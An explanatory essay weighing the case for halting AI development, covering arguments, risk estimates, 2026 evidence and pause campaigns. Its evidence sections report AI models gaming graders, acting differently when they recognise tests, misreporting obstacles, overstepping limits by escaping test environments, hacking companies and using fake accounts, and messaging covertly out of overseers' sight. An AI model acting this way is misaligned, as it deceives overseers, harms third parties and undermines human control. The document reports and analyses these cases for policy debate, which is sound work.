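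The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, objected that RAND's test was too strict. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argued that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A reader complained that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only ways of killing everyone. The reader was right about RAND's scope, but a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence would also want to avoid a permanent loss of control that left people alive. The Observatory did not show, however, that an AI would manage to take control.

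Kraus doubts the third claim for a different reason, which is that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could guard their weights better, biological laboratories could tighten security, and cheaper AI systems could watch the more capable ones for signs of malice. There might also be billions of other AI agents with an interest in stopping any single one from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on humanity's side. If they are right, the same lack of knowledge that makes an AI system dangerous also weakens the defences against it. If alignment is easier than they think, the second and third claims both become less likely.

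The fourth claim requires a sharp divide between AI that people can safely learn from and AI that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier safety methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp divide. If capability rises gradually, people may survive the first serious failures, and engineers can use them to improve the next system. But gradual progress would help less if systems learned to hide their faults from the engineers who need to correct them.

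Kraus also thinks the book underestimates how much society would react along the way. In its fictional takeover, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, faces no real safety testing or meaningful regulation. By 2026, developers were testing their models before release, and several American states had disclosure rules for them. Kraus was right to expect more of a response than the story depicts, but that response may not be adequate.

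### Why a licence might have nothing to require

The fifth claim is that a treaty to halt AI development would work better than other remedies. The obvious alternative is enforcement by regulators, but Scher and colleagues say that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI either.

An aviation authority can require particular tests of an aircraft because engineers have learned over a century how wings crack and engines fail, so they know what a pass means. An authority that licensed superintelligence could check that a company had run every known test, hired qualified staff and kept honest records. But those checks would not establish whether the system would behave well once it could overpower people, so the authority could confirm full compliance and still have no good reason to grant a licence.

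Government involvement can make companies more obedient without making anyone better informed. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nearly everyone in power seems to assume somebody else will solve the problem. They worry that officials may treat AI as a normal technology and fail to understand the challenge at all.

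Not knowing how to make AI safe is a good reason to doubt that a licence would guarantee safety, but not to think that regulation is useless. A regulator who cannot specify a safe design can still require better security, closer monitoring and more time between models, and can pay for research. Whether enforcement is a serious alternative to a halt depends on how much of the danger these measures would remove, which is the question behind the full-compliance test.

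Another alternative to a halt is a "verified slowdown". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a July essay in which the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues propose that the United States and China agree to one. Several companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but slowly, and they would disclose everything except their weights so that outsiders could check their work. Someone could fully accept the argument that a reckless race would end in catastrophe and still prefer this plan, if they thought that slower and more open development would let people learn how to make AI safe in time.

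Barrett and colleagues list further options that governments overlook if they ask only whether to sign a treaty. A country could act alone. Researchers could look for training methods that produce safer systems, since the book's prediction applies only to current techniques. Governments might also worry about catastrophes that don't require superintelligence, such as people using weaker AI to cause harm or institutions slowly decaying. A treaty against superintelligence might do little about those.

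### Why stop before the danger is visible

The sixth claim is about when to stop. Advocates of a halt want to stop well short of superintelligence because nobody knows what size of training run would produce it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the situation to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the driver gets closer every second, cannot see the edge, and might do well to brake. Yoshua Bengio uses a similar image in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, warning that humanity could sleepwalk or even race into a fog that hides a catastrophe.

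Yudkowsky and Soares build this reasoning into *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first article would ban superintelligence and activities that materially advance towards it, citing uncertainty about when superintelligence would arrive. In a note, they consider a smaller first step, with governments preparing to stop but not yet stopping. They advise against it because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

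Uncertainty about how close AI development is to catastrophe is also a reason to doubt that catastrophe is near. Halting long before that point would give up most of AI's benefits for nothing, and uncertainty alone does not show whether stopping too early or too late is more likely. The case for halting depends on stopping too late being much worse, since development that stops too early can resume.

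The driver might also learn something by moving forward slowly. Barrett and colleagues recommend that when people know very little about a system, they make decisions in ways that increase their understanding, such as by deploying it gradually. This is good advice if each small step is survivable and informative. If claim four is right, some step will eventually be neither, and nobody can say in advance which one. Preparing an off switch first, as the smaller step would do, makes sense only if some warning comes while there is still time to use it.

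### A halt compared with enforcement

A halt could fail as well. Countries might cheat, a treaty might collapse, or governments might restart development too early. To use invented figures, if a halt had a one-in-three chance of breaking down and a breakdown led to catastrophe 30% of the time, the risk of catastrophe under a halt would be 10%.

The halt's 10% risk has to be compared with the risk under enforcement. The halt would be much safer if full compliance left a 25% risk, as in the bad case of the earlier example, but more than three times as dangerous if full compliance left only 3%. Someone who thinks these cases equally likely faces an expected risk of 14% under enforcement, so they should prefer the halt. They should prefer it even if they think the bad case is only 32% likely, because 0.32 × 25% + 0.68 × 3% is just over 10%.

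The comparison so far has given enforcement an advantage by assuming perfect compliance while allowing for the halt to fail. If the risk with no safety practices is 30%, enforcement in the favourable case has to achieve about three-quarters of the possible risk reduction to match the halt. In the unfavourable case, even perfect compliance would not match it.

But the comparison has also left out what people would lose by halting. More capable AI might cure diseases, produce cheap energy or make countries richer. Suppose that someone considers the loss of those benefits during a halt as bad as an extra five percentage points of catastrophe risk. The figures then look like this:

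| Risk left by full compliance | Enforcement | Halt | Halt, counting lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Equal chance of 25% or 3% | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| 3% | 3 | 10 | 15 |

The halt still wins in the first row and loses in the last. In the middle row, the lost benefits reverse the answer, and enforcement wins by a single point. People who are very confident about the knowledge gap can therefore ignore modest drawbacks, but for someone who is unsure, the drawbacks may decide the matter. No one has reliable values for any of these numbers, but the calculation identifies what the two sides need to argue about. Showing that a halt would have large drawbacks, or that present safety practices are poor, is not enough to settle whether to halt.

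### What waiting costs

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, examines these costs in a 2026 essay on "capability restraint", his term for any deliberate slowing or stopping of AI development. He begins with the case for restraint, which is that safety research takes time, and people die if developers build dangerous systems before they have done enough of it. Anyone who admits that this could happen but rejects all restraint is in effect planning to die in those cases.

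Delay also has a downside, even if every country obeys and governments let development restart at exactly the right moment. Carlsmith discusses an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, published the same year, that considers only the interests of people alive today. Safe superintelligence might greatly lengthen their lives, and some of them die during every year of waiting. For them, waiting is worthwhile only while it reduces the danger from AI faster than people die of other causes. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually short, perhaps a few years at most. This holds even if the risk from superintelligence starts at 99%, because the best length depends on how fast the risk falls.

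The basic calculation is simple. Let *d* be the yearly chance of dying from something else, and let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence after *t* years. The chance of surviving to enjoy safe superintelligence is then:

(1 − *d*)^*t* × (1 − *r*)

Carlsmith estimates *d*, an average person's yearly risk of death, at about 0.75%, from roughly 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If building now carries a 25% risk, the person's chance of living to see a good outcome is 75%. If a year of research lowers the risk to 24%, that chance rises to about 75.4%, even counting the risk of dying during the wait, so waiting is worth it. If it lowers the risk only to 24.5%, the chance falls to about 74.9%.

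The answer changes for someone who cares mainly about humanity's future. Carlsmith puts the chance that nuclear war, an engineered disease or another non-AI danger destroys that future at only about 0.1% a year, so even the half-point improvement easily justifies a year's delay. Carlsmith concludes that waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points a year, depending on whose interests count, and expects research to achieve that reduction for at least the first few years.

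The formula makes a halt's value depend on what people learn during it. If they learn nothing, every year of waiting counts as a loss. That result comes partly from the assumption that the main aim is to reach a flourishing future with superintelligence, which Carlsmith acknowledges is debatable. Someone who thinks human life is well worth continuing without superintelligence could accept a long halt even if people learned little.

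Carlsmith also criticises advocates who set extremely high standards for restarting, such as a formal proof of safety or near-total agreement among experts. Once research has removed most of the risk, further delay may do more harm than good. Yudkowsky and Soares say they approve of justified risks and do not want a proof, which they think is impossible for a real machine. But they have not said what level of risk would be low enough, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree with Carlsmith in practice.

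Real restraint could do harm in other ways. Carlsmith worries most that an international system strong enough to control AI might concentrate power in one country or institution. Democracies might lose a lead to authoritarian states that then use AI to dominate others. A badly designed pause could provoke a political backlash or create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that causes a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends.

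A long halt might also become less effective each year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Algorithmic progress might well slow if most researchers stopped working on AI. Still, the 10% risk assigned to the halt in the earlier comparison would probably grow unless governments kept tightening the limits.

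Carlsmith nevertheless thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence for several years, and he supports serious efforts to make restraint possible in the real world. He is much less confident about pauses lasting decades.

### Whether a 10% risk is enough

MIRI has made two arguments for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that building superintelligence with present knowledge would almost certainly kill everyone. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

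The second argument answers critics who say that ignorance undermines confident predictions of doom as much as it undermines promises of safety. Kraus is one such critic, and notes that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%. Barrett and colleagues place superintelligence in their most uncertain category, which covers things so unprecedented that nobody can check predictions about them, or the reasoning behind those predictions, against experience. They suspect that nobody could dismiss all the significant objections to the book's case.

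That is a serious problem for a claim of near-certainty, but a much smaller one for the 10% argument, because someone who is deeply unsure has no grounds for putting the risk close to zero either. Kraus accepts this, writing that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

The 10% argument also has weaknesses. The survey collected opinions, and experts have no record of predicting superintelligence correctly. And a 10% risk from building justifies a halt only if halting would leave a smaller risk. In the invented comparison, halting itself carried a 10% risk, so a 10% risk from building would be no reason to stop. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would have drawbacks, including lost benefits and some danger of authoritarian abuse, but judge that a race to superintelligence would be worse.

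The lower figure could also make a treaty harder to keep. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that some country might gamble if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are so much worse that building superintelligence would be "global suicide", so they expect countries to cooperate.

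In an example from Carlsmith, two rival countries face a 10% risk of extinction if both go slowly, but either could raise it to 50% by rushing ahead alone. Each has a strong reason to hold back as long as the other does, even if no one would punish cheating. If rushing raised the risk only from 1% to 5%, winning might look worth the added risk. So the modest premise, though easier to believe, gives governments less reason to keep their promises to each other.

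### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, much depends on which side has the burden of proof. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, puts it on them, arguing that their extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that they offer mostly thought experiments and unexamined premises. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to believe their prediction, but a poor one for deciding whether to allow something, since failing to prove that a new drug will kill patients does not show that doctors should prescribe it.

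Carlsmith would put the burden of proof on developers. He thinks a private company that wants to take a real risk of killing everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and a neutral third party should have to approve it. Like PauseAI's licensing plan, this rule would in effect halt development of any system that nobody knows how to make safe, so deciding who bears the burden of proof settles much of the policy.

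Vermeer rejects this kind of precaution, arguing that shutting AI down makes sense only if people care little about its benefits. Because people care a great deal about them, Vermeer argues, they should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. But someone can value the benefits highly and still think a 10% chance of extinction is too great a risk to take for them. Vermeer's argument works best for people who think the risk is very small, and the RAND team was sceptical of attempts to put a number on it.

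A similar dispute followed an October 2025 public statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported building it. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, dismissed it as a "Stop AI" letter. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blog post about the statement, replied that building superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible is also a policy, and that the critics had offered no meaningful third option. Doing nothing is indeed a choice that needs defending, but third options do exist, including Kokotajlo's slowdown and the conditional pauses that many others prefer.

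One reason to put more of the burden on developers is that a mistaken halt may be easier to undo than a mistaken decision to continue. Barrett and colleagues note that a country could sign a treaty and later withdraw, or decline to sign and join later. Joining later is possible only if no catastrophe happens first. But a country that withdraws may not regain what it gave up, since a rival that ignored the treaty could have gained a lasting economic or military lead. Carlsmith thinks advocates of a halt too often dismiss this danger, even though an authoritarian state that gained permanent control through AI would be very hard to remove.

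## Does the evidence point to missing knowledge or to neglected practices?

The burden of proof matters less when there is good evidence, and 2026 produced a fair amount of it. Developers and outside testers recorded AI models cheating, deceiving people and breaking into real computer systems. Full use of known practices would often have prevented the harm. But nobody has shown how to train the underlying tendencies out of a model entirely, and it is getting harder to check whether anyone has succeeded.

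Training can make a model less inclined to misbehave, and containment, such as cutting off its internet access or monitoring what it does, can stop a model that is still inclined to misbehave from doing damage. Good containment makes up for poor training until the model is capable enough to defeat it. So an incident may have been preventable even if nobody knows how to fix the model that caused it.

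### Training a model to please its grader

Developers teach models many skills by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

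In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research reported a way to tell them apart. They gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded and compared how the copies behaved, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run.

In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On a set of 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers,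 though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

This run included no safety training, so someone who favours enforcement can fairly say that it shows what happens when a developer leaves out a known practice. Højmark and colleagues suspect that standard safety training would not be enough, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will get full marks for good behaviour and leave nothing to penalise. More varied training tasks would not help if the model predicted correctly on those too. They have only preliminary experimental support for this, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. If they are right, though, a developer could do everything a regulator asked and still have a model that behaves well only when it is being graded.

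Another of their results points towards neglected practices. They tested a version of an open OpenAI model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferences, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Developers can probably avoid some of this without new science by closing loopholes in their training tasks so that cheating earns no reward.

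### When passing a test proves less

Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes it harder for regulators to tell safe models from unsafe ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples of how such awareness can affect behaviour, GPT-5.5 had to choose between the style its grader preferred and the style users preferred. It treated the choice as a test and sided with the users. Another model reasoned that it should choose the users because graders would reward that.

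A test can become much weaker evidence of soundness when unsound models recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate models are sound and that sound models always pass. If unsound models pass 20% of the time, a model that passes has an 83% chance of being sound. If unsound models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance without a test.

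A disagreement in October showed that this problem already arises in practice. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive Anthropic model they tested and that newer ones behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had noticed they were being evaluated. A law requiring ten times as many tests of the same kind might not settle that disagreement. In December, AISI reported more generally that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

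Safety cases for AI have a related weakness. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compared them with the safety cases that Britain's nuclear industry began using in 1965. They found that AI safety cases mostly argue that a model is safe to release because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. Engineers test aircraft too, but they justify an aircraft's safety mainly with a record of design decisions that made accidents less likely, starting long before the first flight.

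Feakins and colleagues see this largely as a failure to use existing knowledge, which AI developers and their managers could apply without a scientific breakthrough. Developers could identify hazards at the start, change how they train a model in response, and keep the safety case up to date until they retire the model. Before building a new kind of system, managers could also ask whether better performance justifies reasoning that people find harder to follow.

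But Feakins and colleagues also quote an open question from earlier work on AI safety cases about how far current training encourages deception. Until someone answers it, a developer can document every training decision and still not know which ones made the model safer. Better engineering habits would help developers find out sooner what they don't know, and might stop some projects, but would not provide the missing knowledge.

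### The range between the best and worst models

The best evidence of an adoption gap is how much models differ. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly, or crossing a boundary to finish it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

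| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

If every developer could match OpenAI, nearly all of this cheating would disappear. That suggests some developers use methods that others do not, and that the others could catch up. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to developers, though it pays for its public ones itself. Neither the small number of scenarios nor these sales could plausibly explain a difference between 1% and 63%.

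Google's own models score from 8.0% to 62.8%, so differences between companies don't fully explain the variation. Google may have learned something between one model and the next, or it may have neglected to apply what it already knew to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results don't show which happened, and a low score could also come partly from a model recognising the test.

No company leads on everything, either. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. If each developer adopted the others' best practices, all would probably improve. A regulator could push them to do so by setting a maximum cheating rate, without knowing how any company achieved its results. Developers would then be tempted to train for the test, which is one reason Gray Swan keeps its test questions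 private.

Even at the best rate, 0.8%, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating. Most customers could accept that if the cheating were minor and someone checked the work, but it would be a poor record for a system that could do irreversible harm in a single run.

### Cheap remedies and their limits

In *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), Kouremetis tested the effect of telling 22 models not to cheat on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rate fell by about three-quarters, from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure. Any developer or customer who gave no such instruction was neglecting a precaution that takes almost no effort. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instruction, and four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also moved from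 searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

Misunderstanding cannot explain all of this. AISI also found cheating in its cybersecurity tests in 2026, although it had not prompted any model to cheat. It regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out. Clearer rules would not have helped there, since the model had already identified the actions as forbidden.

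Catching one agent's cheating may not be enough to stop its teammates from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new task with no teammates' work to copy (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none).

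These results count against the practice of checking agents' work and rejecting what is bad, but they don't show that every practice would fail. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer could therefore try deleting a rejected cheat before other agents see it, or limiting what agents can share. Such measures would reduce the spread, but they wouldn't explain why so many agents copy behaviour they know a reviewer has rejected.

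Monitoring looks more promising. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if developers applied it.

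This is about as clear as evidence of an adoption gap gets, but a catalogue includes only incidents that somebody discovered, so it would miss any agent that successfully hid what it did. Monitoring also often catches an agent only after it has acted, which is soon enough if the agent deleted a file but may be too late if it attacked a hospital or a power grid.

### The break-ins of 2026

The most publicised incidents happened during tests. The July attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment. Faisal reports that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also reached four other public services. MeriTalk also lists a Meta model that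 hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

The test was badly designed. The newsletter EHO Musings notes that OpenAI's models had never completed nearly a quarter of its tasks, and that METR judged at least 30% of them impossible as set. The agents had a clear way to succeed but no acceptable way to report that they could not. OpenAI could have taken the ordinary precautions of removing the impossible tasks, rewarding honest reports of failure and isolating the agents properly. Yet people often set impossible tasks by accident, and a trustworthy agent would not respond to one by breaking into another company.

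On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and it found a fourth in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally limit Claude's use for hacking, as is usual in such tests.

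The fourth break-in happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. The wider search suggests that such incidents are rare. It also shows that Anthropic could have found the January break-in much earlier, and mandatory monitoring and reporting could correct that kind of lapse.

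Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, goes beyond the configuration error and blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models but had not managed to remove them, which supports the knowledge-gap premise. It also let models with these known faults run in poorly secured tests, which was neglect.

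The incidents in a test by AISI are harder to blame on a mistake, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. The models' task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people or organisations. In one case, described by XenoSpectrum, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported in August that agents based on OpenAI models also took unauthorised actions online.

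AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. That change would have prevented the harm, just as a correct configuration would have prevented Anthropic's other incidents. But many customers want AI agents specifically for work on the open internet. Cutting off access isn't an option for that work, and it doesn't fix the alignment problem in an agent that is safe only when disconnected.

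Both camps have used these events. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited them in support of a bill to ban superintelligence, and Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a September commentary. The case for stricter security is very strong, since simple precautions would have stopped every known break-in. The incidents support a halt only if the tendencies they revealed will persist in more capable systems despite those precautions.

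### From present models to superintelligence

None of these models is a superintelligence. METR thinks the most serious incidents in its catalogue approached what agents would need to set up a small operation outside their developer's control, but that sustaining it against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities they have shown. All the evidence so far therefore comes from systems that people could stop.

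MIRI extrapolates from easier problems that developers have not solved, such as lying. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have also not fully stopped users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or models from exploiting loopholes. They expect much tougher problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

The opposing argument is that measured behaviour has improved as models have become more capable. The model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests is one of the most capable on the market. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and in Anthropic's own tests newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. If growing capability always made alignment harder more quickly than developers learned, behaviour should have got worse. On this view, the remaining faults are ordinary engineering problems that developers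 are gradually solving with existing methods.

The improvement is not uniform. OpenAI found in two tests that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool substantially reduced it. A lower rate of misbehaviour also does not necessarily mean less danger. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that more capable models could do more harm when they cheat, and cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often. If the rate fell to a tenth while the average harm per incident grew a hundredfold, the expected harm would be ten times greater.

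MIRI's argument also has a weakness. If today's lying and cheating are evidence that developers cannot align superintelligence, then a large fall in both must count as evidence against that claim. The 2026 figures weaken the claim that developers cannot solve the easier problems, particularly for cheating. They do not test the theoretical claim that harder problems will appear later, because no present model is capable enough to show those problems.

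Work on reward-seeking suggests one way good results now could turn bad later. A model that seeks its grader's approval may behave very well only while people can supervise and change it. Its improvements on ordinary tests would then come from better predicting what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish this from real progress, because it does not require telling the model during the test what its grader prefers. If released models, with all their safety training, became less sensitive to their graders' preferences from one generation to the next, that would support the optimistic reading much better than falling cheating rates can.

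## What do pause campaigns and bills demand, and what would let development resume?

In proposals from campaigners and legislators, a "pause" could last six months or forever. The proposals also differ in what would stop and who would have to stop. The condition for resuming is the best sign of whether a proposal depends on our not knowing how to make AI safe, because a pause justified only by that ignorance should end when somebody learns how. Several well-known proposals would end the pause for other reasons, such as a date passing or a government department opening, and some would never end it.

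### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked laboratories to pause publicly for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. If they did not do so quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

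One of the signatories' reasons for a pause was that not even the developers could understand or reliably control their systems, which is close to the premise that no one knows how to make AI safe. They also worried about propaganda and the automation of jobs. They objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", an objection that would still apply if alignment were solved.

During the six months, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that would make any system following them safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The plan assumed that people could work out adequate rules fairly soon, or at least make a useful start. Someone who expects alignment to take decades has little reason to share that assumption. The pause was to last "at least" six months, but the institute did not say what would justify extending it.

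No major laboratory paused, and Musk founded an AI company that year. But the letter showed that many experts would sign a call to stop, and later campaigns borrowed from it.

### Science and public consent

In October 2025 the institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, a much shorter text with a much larger demand. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be built safely and controllably and strong public support. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The statement now has well over 100,000 signatures.

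The scientific condition covers both gaps, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be safe. Learning how to align such a system would close the knowledge gap, but scientists would not agree that it will be safe if they expected careless companies to ignore the method. The prohibition would remain until people also trusted the developers and their regulators.

Public support is a separate requirement with a different justification. If nearly every expert came to think superintelligence was safe, but most people still did not want it because they expected to lose their jobs, the prohibition would continue. Public enthusiasm alone could not lift the ban either. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms alongside extinction, which helps explain why it attracted people who agree on little else.

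The signatories did not say how either condition would be measured. They did not specify which scientists would count, how many would have to agree, or who would declare that they had. Scientists could also reach a consensus and be wrong. A statement of about thirty words is too short to settle such questions, but a law based on it would have to settle them, and some signatories might then find that they disagreed.

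### PauseAI, Stop AI and ControlAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. Its volunteer groups in more than a dozen countries lobby politicians and hold legal protests, often timed to coincide with international AI summits. In June 2025 its members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of releasing a model without the safety information it had promised. Google already knew how to publish such information, so the protest was about its failure to do so rather than about unsolved safety problems.

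PauseAI bases its main proposal on the claim that no one knows how to make AI safe. It wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would have to approve training runs above a fairly low size, for which PauseAI suggests one billion parameters (also called weights). Developers would have to guarantee the safety of general systems that exceed a trillion parameters, 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) of training, or the expected abilities of GPT-4.

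PauseAI would require strong democratic control as well as safety, because it thinks superintelligence is too powerful for one company or country to control. A company that solved alignment in secret and kept the result to itself would not meet the group's political demands or the terms of its proposed treaty.

PauseAI wants individual countries, especially the United States, to start pausing immediately, but it does not expect any of them to hold back for long while rivals continue. It also supports measures that have other purposes but would slow AI, such as banning training on copyrighted material and holding companies liable for crimes people commit with their models. Its plan would probably have to become stricter over time. If training a dangerous system eventually costs only a few thousand dollars, the group thinks governments should consider restricting improvements to computer chips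 and the publication of new algorithms.

Stop AI, a smaller group based around San Francisco, wants a permanent end to the development of general-purpose AI and the destruction of existing general-purpose models. Its members practise civil disobedience, and police have arrested several for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group argues that nobody could ever prove that such a system would remain safe, which is a stronger claim than that nobody yet knows how to make one safe. There would be no point in setting a condition for resuming development if the group is right. But if it is wrong, its demands would permanently give up the benefits of safe AI, including those of chatbots that people already use.

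Other protesters have asked for far less. In September 2025, hunger strikers sat outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. One of the London strikers wanted DeepMind to say publicly that it would stop if all the other major developers did. According to the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also pause. No company can meet that condition alone, so his statement did not require DeepMind to do anything at the time, but it could matter if governments ever negotiated a joint stop.

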